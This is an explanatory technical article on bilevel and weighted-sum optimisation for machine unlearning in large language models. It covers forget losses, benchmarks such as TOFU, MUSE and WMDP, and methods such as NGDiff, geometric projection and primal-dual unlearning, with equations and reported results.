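# Bilevel optimisation for unlearning in large language models

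## What unlearning asks for, and what a bilevel problem is

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned, without retraining it from scratch or damaging its other abilities. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots, this might be a person's home address, the text of a series of novels, or practical knowledge about dangerous viruses. Most methods use fine-tuning, which trains the finished model for a short while longer on a new objective. One part of that objective rewards forgetting and the other rewards keeping everything else, and the two usually conflict. Researchers commonly add the two parts together with a fixed weight. Bilevel optimisation instead nests one inside the other, and the researchers who use it disagree about which belongs inside.

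The oldest reason for unlearning is privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their data, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, take that right to cover data inside trained models. In their example, two people request deletion 31 days apart, so a provider with 30 days to answer each request has to unlearn twice in a row. Lawsuits over copyrighted training text give developers another reason. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry instead that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They argue that a model without the knowledge needed for such attacks cannot reveal it, even to a user who has found a way round its refusals.

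### Removing data and removing a capability

Unlearning is most cleanly defined in terms of data. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and now wants to remove part of it, the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$, leaving the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$. The ideal result is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on $\mathcal{D}_r$ alone. Retraining an LLM for every request is far too expensive, so *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets the goal as fine-tuning the existing model until it behaves like the retrained one.

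A model can meet this goal and still know some of what the forget set contained, because a retrained model can learn some of it from other texts and guess some of the rest. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for a model that had to unlearn a set of news articles. On questions about those articles, the original model scores 62.9 out of 100 and the retrained model 33.3, so an unlearned model that scores zero has forgotten too much. Forgetting more than a retrained model would is called over-forgetting, and it matters for privacy as well as quality. If a model does conspicuously badly on one patient's record, an observer can infer that the record was once in the training data.

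Unlearning can also target a capability. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows the target to be data, knowledge or an ability of the model, and the choice changes what counts as success. Li and colleagues want a model to lose its knowledge of bioweapons, whichever documents taught it. Their forget set is a sample representing the whole field, and the method succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions about the field, including ones the sample doesn't cover. Comparison with a model retrained without the sampled documents is a poor test here, because that model might keep the capability nearly intact.

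In the textbook definition, the retain set is all the remaining training data. Experiments also replace this with a much smaller collection of text that stands for what the model should still know and do. Li and colleagues used general text from Wikipedia, although they had also collected a retain set of biology papers. They found that the method worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it had just lost.

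### The forget losses

Training adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, so as to lower a number called the loss. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The ordinary training loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is small when the model finds the right answer likely. Unlearning keeps this ordinary loss for the retain set; call its average there $r(\theta)$, the retain loss. For the forget set it needs some other loss that is low when forgetting has succeeded; call its average $f(\theta)$, the forget loss. The weighted sum is then

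$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) + \lambda\, r(\theta),$$

with a fixed number $\lambda \ge 0$ that sets how much retention counts. The choice of $f$ matters to everything that follows, and in particular it matters how low $f$ can go.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** simply flips the sign of the ordinary loss:

$$f_{\mathrm{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising the ordinary loss on the forget set. Training lowered the loss on this data, and raising it again is meant to undo that training. But the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the GA loss has no lowest value. The gradient also stays large as the model forgets. For the forgotten answer's score, it is proportional to $1-\pi_\theta$, which is close to its maximum when the answer is already very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues ran GA on its own and saw what they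 call catastrophic collapse. The model briefly came closer to the retrained one, then its general ability fell to zero and it produced gibberish. Adding a retain loss to GA gives gradient difference (GradDiff), a standard baseline, which slows the collapse but leaves the unbounded term in place.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** was the reply of Zhang and colleagues. They started from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected half. Every answer in the forget set counts as rejected. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning and a positive constant $\beta$, the loss is

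$$f_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The ratio compares the answer's probability now with its probability at the start. As the ratio shrinks towards zero, the loss shrinks towards $\log 1 = 0$ and can go no lower. The gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

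which equals 1 at the start and falls as the answer becomes less likely.

How fast the weight falls depends on $\beta$. Lee and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$, which makes it fall slowly. An answer whose probability has dropped to a thousandth of its starting value still gets a weight of 0.67. For the weight to fall to 0.002, the probability has to drop by a factor of $10^{30}$. An answer of fifty tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) reaches that point once each token has become four times less likely.

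Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common with each other, NPO moves the weights away from their starting point much more slowly than GA. The distance grows in proportion to the number of training steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, NPO in this setting still drifts for as long as training continues. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, make the same complaint about full-size models, writing that NPO "damps but never reaches zero".

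**SimNPO**, by Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model. They noticed that NPO treats easy and hard examples badly. In a test on questions about fictitious authors, NPO matched the retrained model well on the half of the forget set with the longer answers (0.81 on a scale that ends at 1) and less well on the shorter half (0.58). Their loss takes account of the answer's length $|y|$. Let $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean). With their usual settings the loss comes to

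$$f_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\bar p^{\,\beta}\right).$$

This loss has the same form as NPO, but uses the per-token probability in place of the ratio. Its lower bound is also zero, which the model approaches but never reaches. With an optional margin term, the probabilities must fall further before the loss becomes small. Fan and colleagues normally leave this term out because it damages the model's other abilities faster.

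**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** does not look at answers at all. It comes from Li and colleagues and acts on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the form now in use. Write $z_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer, $u$ for a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ for a positive constant. Then

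$$f_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \left\lVert z_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{for text } x \text{ in the forget set,}$$

while the matching retain loss is the squared distance between the new activations and the original model's activations on retain text. In plain words, whenever the model reads hazardous material, training steers its internal state towards the same meaningless point, so that later layers have nothing useful to work with. One version of Li and colleagues' paper calls the method CUT and uses a less arbitrary target. It takes the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" it, and shifts the model's state in the novice's direction.

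RMU's forget loss is a squared distance to a finite target point, so it cannot fall below zero. A model could in principle reach zero if its trainable layers are flexible enough to map every forget token to that point. NPO and SimNPO would reach their lower bounds only if the model gave the forget answer a probability of exactly zero, which it cannot do because the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

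| Forget loss | Lowest value | Can a model reach it? | Push on an answer that is already very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | none | no | full strength |
| NPO | 0 | no, only approach it | weak, but never zero |
| SimNPO | 0 | no, only approach it | weak, but never zero |
| RMU | 0 | in principle | depends on the distance to the target activations |

Newer losses exist, some designed to stop completely once a token counts as forgotten, but the older ones remain the common reference. *Confess What You Know* (September 2026) uses GA, GradDiff and NPO as representative objectives. It adds a fourth approach that trains the model to answer "I don't know", which is ordinary training with a harmless answer in place of the real one.

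### The test sets

**TOFU** (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the most controlled of the tests. It provides profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model has no information about them until the experimenter fine-tunes it on the profiles. The task is then to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). The ideal, a model retrained without those authors, is practical to produce because it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors.

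TOFU has two main scores. *Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question in the forget set, the truth ratio measures how likely the model finds wrong answers relative to a right one. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two models' truth ratios come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, since the test then fails to distinguish the two models. *Model utility* combines the model's performance on the retained fictitious authors, on real authors and on facts about the world. In the 5% test of Fan and colleagues, the original model has a forget quality of 0.00 and a utility of 0.62, and the retrained model has 1.00 and 0.62. GA gets about $2\times10^{-9}$ and 0.00. A model that has collapsed into gibberish scores as badly on forget quality as one that has forgotten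 nothing, because neither resembles the retrained model.

Not every paper reports these two numbers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues keep model utility but replace forget quality with two direct measures on the forget set: the probability of the correct answer, and the word overlap between that answer and the model's output. They combine all three in a harmonic mean, a type of average that a single poor score pulls down sharply.

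**MUSE** uses real text. Its News part takes BBC articles that appeared after August 2023 and splits them at random, with about 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. In its Books part the forget set is the Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens), and the retain set is material from a fan encyclopedia about them (0.5 million). The Books task is therefore delicate: the model should lose the novels and keep the facts that fans have written down about the same stories. Lee and colleagues measure the following:

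- *VerbMem* counts verbatim copying. The tester feeds the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and measures how much the continuation overlaps with the real one. The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order.
- *KnowMem* counts knowledge. The tester asks questions about the text and measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. On the forget set a low score is good; on the retain set a high score is good, and there it serves as the measure of utility.
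- *PrivLeak* counts traces of past training. It rests on a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's loss on a text whether that text was in the training data. The attack tries to tell the forget set apart from similar articles that the model never saw, and PrivLeak is the relative difference between its success on the unlearned model and its success on the retrained one.

PrivLeak should be near zero. A large negative value means that the model has forgotten too little, and a large positive one suggests that it has forgotten too much. On News, Fan and colleagues report −98.7% for the original model and +108.9% for NPO, so NPO is about as far from zero as the original model, but in the other direction. On VerbMem, the retrained model scores 20.8 and NPO scores 2.5, which also suggests that NPO forgets too much. MUSE also measures how well a method handles larger forget sets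 and several requests in sequence.

**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for a capability using multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (4,157 of them, according to Li and colleagues' abstract). Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the writers asked about knowledge that is closely related to the hazard, comes before it or forms one component of it, and experts removed anything too sensitive. An unlearning method does well if it lowers accuracy on WMDP towards 25% while maintaining scores on other tests, usually MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversation.

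Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with good scores. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while average accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its harmless introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what they wanted to remove. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

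**KnowUnDo** tests whether a method can follow legal boundaries between what to remove and what to keep. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) introduced it, taking the boundaries from US copyright law, the GDPR and California's privacy act. *GRAIL* (2025) describes the data as matched parts. The privacy data pair personal information to remove, such as phone numbers and addresses, with non-sensitive information about users to keep. The copyright data pair infringing excerpts to remove with public-domain or fair-use text to keep. A method that erases everything about a person therefore fails. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' experiments, as in TOFU, the model learns the target knowledge through fine-tuning shortly before the test, so they test whether unlearning can reverse that recent fine-tuning.

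These tests were still in regular use in 2026; *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for one, treats TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the representative set.

### General and simple bilevel problems

A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem among its constraints. In general it has two variables. The upper (or outer) level chooses $x$. The lower (or inner) level responds with a $y$ that is best for its own objective, given that $x$:

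$$\min_{x,\,y} \; F(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in \arg\min_{y'} \, G(x,y').$$

Here "arg min" means the set of points where a function takes its lowest value. The upper level cannot set $y$ directly, so the choice of $x$ has to account for how $y$ depends on it, much as a government sets a tax knowing that firms will adjust to it.

Training itself can play the part of the lower level. Jia and colleagues attach a weight $w_i$ to each training example and write the trained model as a function of the weights,

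$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. With all the weights at 1 this is the original model. Set the weights of the forget set to 0 and it is the retrained model. An upper level could search for the best $w$ by some further criterion, but to do so efficiently it would need to know how the trained model shifts when $w$ changes a little. That derivative exists (it is the implicit gradient), and it even yields a one-step recipe for unlearning. The recipe requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model, which is out of the question for an LLM without heavy approximation.

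The bilevel methods for unlearning mostly avoid this by working with a *simple* bilevel problem, in which both levels optimise the same variable. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, write it with the forget loss below and the retain loss above:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; r(\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \, f(\theta).$$

Here the lower problem defines a set $\Theta$ of allowed solutions and the upper problem selects the one with the best $r$, so there is no response to anticipate. Despite the names, the lower level has priority. The upper level only breaks ties among the lower level's best solutions, so no improvement in $r$, however large, can justify even a tiny worsening of $f$.

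In a toy example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, $\theta$ is a single number. The lower loss is $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, which has its minimum value, 2, everywhere from −1 to 1. The upper loss is $(\theta-2)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=2$. The solution has to minimise the lower loss, so it is $\theta=1$, the point in the interval nearest to 2.

They use the example to argue that a weighted sum is a different problem, and add that with a huge weight on the lower loss any point in the interval becomes optimal. But the weighted sum does better than that. The minimiser of $(\theta-2)^2 + \mu\,(|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|)$ is $2-\mu$ when $\mu$ is below 1, and exactly 1, the bilevel solution, for every $\mu$ from 1 upwards. This works because the lower loss has a sharp corner at $\theta = 1$. With a smooth lower loss, such as the squared distance from the interval, the minimiser is $1 + 1/(1+\mu)$,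 which approaches 1 as $\mu$ grows but never reaches it. So in this example the weighted sum either gives the bilevel solution once the weight on the lower loss is large enough, or approaches it as the weight grows without limit. Whether a modest fixed weight falls far short of that solution in a real model is an empirical question.

The order of the levels can matter a great deal. If we swap them in the toy example, so that $(\theta-2)^2$ is the lower-level loss, the only allowed solution is $\theta = 2$ and the other loss has no influence. The upper level of a simple bilevel problem can affect the result only if the lower level has more than one solution. This is plausible for an LLM, since many different settings of its billions of weights can produce the same behaviour on a small dataset, but it is an assumption.

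The forget losses also pose a problem. GA has no minimum, so if it is the lower loss, $\Theta$ is empty and the upper level has nothing to choose from. Strictly, the same is true of NPO and SimNPO, since no model attains their floor of zero. Using any of these losses at the lower level therefore requires relaxing the definition. Reisizadeh and colleagues look for a point where the gradient of the forget loss is zero. Another option is to replace "lowest possible" with "low enough". Toufikuzzaman and colleagues do this for retention with a retain budget, which is the highest retain loss the method allows.

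### Inner loops that do not solve the inner problem

The definition requires the lower level to be solved, but algorithms for LLMs almost never solve it, because that would mean training to completion before every upper-level step. The inner loop in these papers is usually a handful of gradient steps. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues make this approximation explicit by writing the lower level with an approximate-equality sign. They run a small number $K$ of steps on random batches of retain data, then take one outer step towards forgetting. Both loops change the same weights, so the outer step also moves the model away from where the inner loop left it.

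A small example shows how alternating steps can change the solution. Let the inner loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the outer loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The true bilevel solution is 0, because the inner loss has no other minimum. Suppose an algorithm alternates $K$ inner steps with one outer step, all with step size 0.1, until the values settle. With $K=1$, $\theta$ is about 0.53 after each outer step, roughly halfway between the two minima. With $K=5$, it is 0.21. With $K=50$, the inner loop brings $\theta$ almost back to 0 each time, but the next outer step moves it to 0.10. For small $K$, the algorithm reaches a compromise like that of a weighted sum, with the step counts and step sizes acting as the weight. Which objective has priority therefore depends on these settings and any extra constraints, as well as on which loss is in which loop.

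## The case for one combined objective

A developer can improve on the weighted sum $f(\theta)+\lambda\,r(\theta)$ without moving to a nested problem. Researchers have tried better losses, weights that change during training, updates that avoid directions that harm retention, and a hard limit on the retain loss. All of these keep the forget and retain losses in a single training loop.

### The weighted sum and its update

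Gradient descent on the weighted sum repeats one step,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\,\nabla r(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step needs two gradients, one from a batch of forget data and one from a batch of retain data. The nested method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues needs $K+2$: one for each of its $K$ inner steps, and two for the outer step, which uses both losses. With $K=5$ that is seven gradients per update. The weighted sum also has no inner loop whose length and step size someone has to choose.

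Some theory supports the combined objective. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) treat forgetting and retention as two tasks and seek a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other model does better on one task without doing worse on the other. For any positive $\lambda$, a model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, since any model that beat it in this way would have a lower sum. So a developer could in principle try a range of weights and pick the trade-off they prefer.

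The guarantee covers only the global minimum, as Bu and colleagues note, and training may stop elsewhere. They use gradient ascent as the forget loss, which leaves the combined objective with no minimum. They also point out that a model that remembers everything perfectly is Pareto optimal too, though it is useless for unlearning. If part of the frontier of achievable trade-offs bends inwards, no choice of $\lambda$ selects the models on that part.

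A model with two parameters shows why $\lambda$ is hard to choose in practice. Suppose that at some step $\nabla r = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla f = (-3, 4)$. The forget gradient is five times as long as the retain gradient, and the two partly oppose each other. With $\lambda = 1$ the combined gradient is $(-2, 4)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against it changes each loss by approximately $-\eta$ times the dot product of that loss's gradient with the combined gradient, so the forget loss falls by about $22\eta$ and the retain loss rises by about $2\eta$. A $\lambda$ above 3 would have prevented the rise at this step, but the required value changes as the gradients change during training.

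### Changing the loss or the data

Some of the trouble may come from the losses being summed. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum but replaces NPO's forget loss. NPO trains the model to avoid an answer without giving it a replacement, and writing good replacements takes knowledge of the subject. The new method makes two altered versions of the model's own next-token distribution by boosting or damping the tokens the model is most confident about, then trains the model towards the preferred version and away from the other.

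On the 10% TOFU task, they report a forget quality of 0.86, against 0.45 for the best competing method. These scores are p-values, and both are far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result shows that one-level methods can pass this test, but the gap does not mean that the model forgot twice as much.

The conflict between goals may also depend on the format of the data. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of three unlearning goals in the last three layers of a small Llama model. The goals were to remove the target knowledge while keeping general ability, to keep answering questions about neighbouring topics, and to resist prompts that start the model's answer for it. The similarity was only 0.04 to 0.08 when the data mixed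 raw passages with questions and answers, but it became strongly positive after the researchers rewrote everything as questions and answers.

This is some evidence for the weighted sum, because goals whose gradients agree need less balancing. But the first goal includes both forgetting and general retention, so the measurement doesn't show how much those two conflict.

### Letting the weight adapt

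Bu and colleagues let the weight change at every step. Their method, normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), scales both gradients to length 1 before adding them:

$$u = \frac{\nabla f}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert} + \frac{\nabla r}{\lVert\nabla r\rVert}.$$

Apart from its length, this is the weighted sum's direction with $\lambda = \lVert\nabla f\rVert / \lVert\nabla r\rVert$, so a larger forget gradient gives retention more weight. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, the dot product of $u$ with $\nabla r$ is $\lVert\nabla r\rVert(1+\cos\varphi)$, and its dot product with $\nabla f$ has the same form. Neither can be negative, so a small enough step lowers both losses to first order unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the two-weight example, $u = (0.4, 0.8)$ and the retain loss now falls.

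The step size has to be small enough for this to hold, and NGDiff sets it automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at the current weights and at a nearby point on either side along the update direction, fits a parabola through the three values, and chooses the step size at the parabola's minimum. Because this calculation uses only the retain loss, the step size shrinks towards zero when a step in the chosen direction can no longer improve retention, and forgetting slows down too.

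Bu and colleagues compared NGDiff with three fixed weights on the 10% TOFU task, using gradient ascent as the forget loss throughout. Each cell below gives verbatim memory of the forget set (lower is better), then utility (higher is better). Utility here is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set, a narrower measure than TOFU's own.

| Model | $\lambda = 9$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1/9$ | NGDiff |
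|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.43 |

No fixed weight in the table works across models. Equal weighting removes almost all verbatim memory from Llama2-7B but barely changes Mistral-7B. NGDiff does much better on four of the five models. On Falcon-1B it is no better than $\lambda = 9$, and its utility of 0.43 is well below the 70% of the original score that Bu and colleagues count as success.

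Most of the gain seems to come from the normalised gradients. On Phi-1.5, NGDiff with a hand-tuned step size had a verbatim memory score of 0.02 and a utility of 0.61, and the automatic step size raised utility to 0.75. Adding the automatic step size to the $\lambda=9$ baseline cut its verbatim memory from 0.81 to 0.20, but its utility fell from 0.99 to 0.42.

The success criteria are a weak point. Bu and colleagues count verbatim memory below 0.1 as success. On MUSE News, NGDiff reduced Llama2-7B's verbatim memory from 0.56 to 0.04, while the retrained model in Fan and colleagues' tests scored about 0.21 on a closely related measure. By that comparison, NGDiff over-forgets the wording of the articles. It was less thorough in removing their content, lowering the score on questions about the articles from 0.76 to 0.46.

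### Separating the two gradients

NGDiff rescales the forget gradient but keeps its direction, including any part that damages retention. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that part. To first order, a step changes the loss on a retain example only if it has a component along that example's gradient. A step at right angles to all the retain gradients therefore leaves the retain loss unchanged, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the step size.

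Their method, GU, takes a small batch of retain examples, computes a gradient for each, and treats the space that these gradients span as protected. Write $P_\perp$ for the projection that deletes everything inside that space. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \rho\,\bigl(P_\perp \nabla f(\theta) + \beta\, \nabla r(\theta)\bigr),$$

with step size $\rho$ and a constant $\beta \ge 0$ for how strongly to improve retention at the same time. "Right angles" here means right angles after the optimiser has rescaled each weight, because common optimisers such as Adam do not move the model straight along the gradient.

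In the two-weight example, the projection deletes the $-3$ from $\nabla f = (-3, 4)$. With $\beta = 1$ the direction is $(1, 4)$. For small steps of equal length, the three directions compare as follows, per unit of step length:

| Method | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.45 | −4.92 |
| NGDiff | −0.45 | −2.24 |
| GU, $\beta = 1$ | −0.24 | −3.15 |

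Both repairs protect retention by forgetting more slowly. With a single retain gradient, GU is another adaptive weight, since $\nabla f + 4\nabla r$ also gives $(1, 4)$. Bu and colleagues list an older projection method, PCGrad, among the adaptive weights for this reason. With several retain gradients, GU protects each example in the batch, whereas a single weight can only protect their average. GU also removes the shared component when forgetting and retention agree, and so loses some progress that would not have harmed retention.

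Zhou and colleagues add GU to eight existing methods. Its clearest success is with CEU, a forget loss that drives model utility to zero on the 10% TOFU task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding GU raises utility to 0.58 and leaves the forget score unchanged. GU also improves both forgetting and retention with SimNPO. Extraction strength, a measure of how easily a tester can get the model to reproduce a text, falls from 0.18 to 0.11 on the forget set and rises from 0.46 to 0.54 on the retain set. GU's projection adds under 3% to running time and under 5% to memory use.

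The gains are uneven. With NPO on MUSE News, GU makes forgetting slightly worse and leaves retention about the same. In the WMDP cybersecurity test, a reweighted form of gradient ascent (WGA) lowers accuracy to about chance on both the hazardous questions (25%) and the general MMLU exam (26%). Adding GU brings MMLU accuracy back up to 55%, but it also raises accuracy on the hazardous questions to 38%. SimNPO barely unlearns with or without GU. The original model scores 44.5% on the hazardous questions, SimNPO 41.9%, and SimNPO with GU 41.8%.

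The guarantee covers only one small step and the retain examples in the current batch, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on representative retain data. Small second-order errors can still add up over a long run.

### A retain budget with a learned multiplier

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, question whether unlearning should be lowering the retain loss in the first place. The original model already does well on the retain set, so it's enough to stop it getting much worse. Pushing the retain loss down further risks overfitting to the retain set and makes forgetting harder. They replace the weighted sum with a constrained problem,

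$$\min_\theta\; f(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r(\theta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1+\alpha)\, r(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. The developer chooses $\alpha$, and $\alpha = 0.1$ means that the retain loss may rise by at most 10%. A retain budget like this is easier to interpret than a weight.

For the forget loss they want the model to have no preference among possible next tokens. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. With $V$ tokens and logits $z_1,\dots,z_V$ at one position of a forget answer, the logit-margin loss is

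$$\Bigl(\max_k z_k - \frac1V\sum_{k=1}^V z_k\Bigr)^2,$$

averaged over the positions in the answer and over the forget set. It is zero exactly when all the logits are equal, so that every token has probability $1/V$. The margin also limits how confident the model can be. If the top logit is at most 1 above the average and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, no token can have a probability above about 1 in 11,800.

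Entesari and colleagues prefer this squared-margin loss to maximising entropy, the standard way of making a distribution uniform, because they say the margin loss's gradient does not vanish near the target. It does vanish, since the derivative of a squared margin goes to zero along with the margin. But close to uniform, the gradient on the top logit is about $2V$ times as large as with the entropy loss, so the margin loss could still have a practical advantage.

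To solve the constrained problem they use its Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = f(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl(r(\theta)-\varepsilon\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which the weight $\lambda$ has become a variable, the multiplier. Their algorithm, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), runs like this:

1. *Warm start.* For the first few passes through the data, keep $\lambda$ at a starting value $\lambda_0$ and train on the Lagrangian. This phase is ordinary weighted-sum training.
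2. *Primal update.* On each later batch, take one step on the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\bigl(\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\nabla r(\theta)\bigr)$.
3. *Dual update.* Then take one step on the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (r(\theta) - \varepsilon)\bigr)$.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate until training ends. Suppose the budget is 1.1 and $\eta_\lambda = 0.5$. A batch with a retain loss of 1.3 raises the multiplier by 0.1, and a batch with a retain loss of 0.9 lowers it by the same amount. If the retain loss stays within the budget for long enough, $\lambda$ reaches zero and PDU trains on forgetting alone until the retain loss exceeds the budget again. PDU requires one more addition per batch than training with a fixed weight.

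The theory behind this needs both losses to be convex. They can be convex in the model's output probabilities but are not convex in a neural network's parameters, and Entesari and colleagues rely on large models being flexible enough for the difference to matter little. In the convex case, every achievable budget with some slack has a fixed weight that gives the same optimal value, so PDU is a way of finding that weight during training. Without convexity, some budgets may have no matching weight.

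PDU was tested on the 10% TOFU task with four models. Each cell shows model utility followed by forget success, which is the harmonic mean of three measures on the forget set: one minus the probability of the correct answer, one minus the word overlap between the model's output and that answer, and the truth ratio.

| Model | Retrained | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.43 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.74 |
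| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.93 |

PDU has the highest forget success on every model and the highest utility on all but Gemma, where RMU's is slightly higher. (GradDiff's zeros come from models that answer forget questions with no text, which makes the truth ratio zero.) But the retrained models score only 0.67 to 0.69 on forget success, so by that reference PDU over-forgets, and heavily on the three larger models. This is because its optimisation problem sets a budget for the damage to retention but doesn't stop forgetting at the level of a retrained model. Entesari and colleagues warn that over-forgetting can make relearning attacks easier, but they don't test such attacks.

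The uniform target also makes the models' writing less fluent. An LLM judge gave PDU's models between 7.3 and 8.0 out of 10 for fluency, compared with 9.7 to 9.8 for the retrained models, which answer fluently even about authors absent from their training data. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower scores to incoherent answers on the forget set and report normal fluency elsewhere.

On MUSE News the results are mixed. With Llama 2 7B, PDU has the lowest memory score on the forget set of any method tested (0.29, compared with 0.25 for the retrained model), but also the lowest score on retained knowledge, which drops from 0.56 to 0.40. Either training ended with the retain loss above its limit, or limiting the average retain loss did not protect the answers to questions about the retained articles. With the 13B model, plain GradDiff is slightly better than PDU on forgetting (0.287 against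 0.289, where lower is better) and clearly better on retention (0.49 against 0.45).

All the baselines used $\lambda = 1$. Bu and colleagues found that results varied widely with the weight, so this comparison gives little evidence of how PDU would do against a well-tuned fixed weight. PDU also differs from the baselines in both its forget loss and its constraint, so the main comparison can't separate their effects.

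### Priority without a second level

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a fixed weight cannot put one goal first. With $\lambda = 1$, the weighted sum falls whenever the retain loss falls by more than the forget loss rises. Someone with a legal duty to delete data doesn't want to trade forgetting for retention, whatever the weight. Reisizadeh and colleagues also report that, with a fixed weight, NPO's updates keep switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention.

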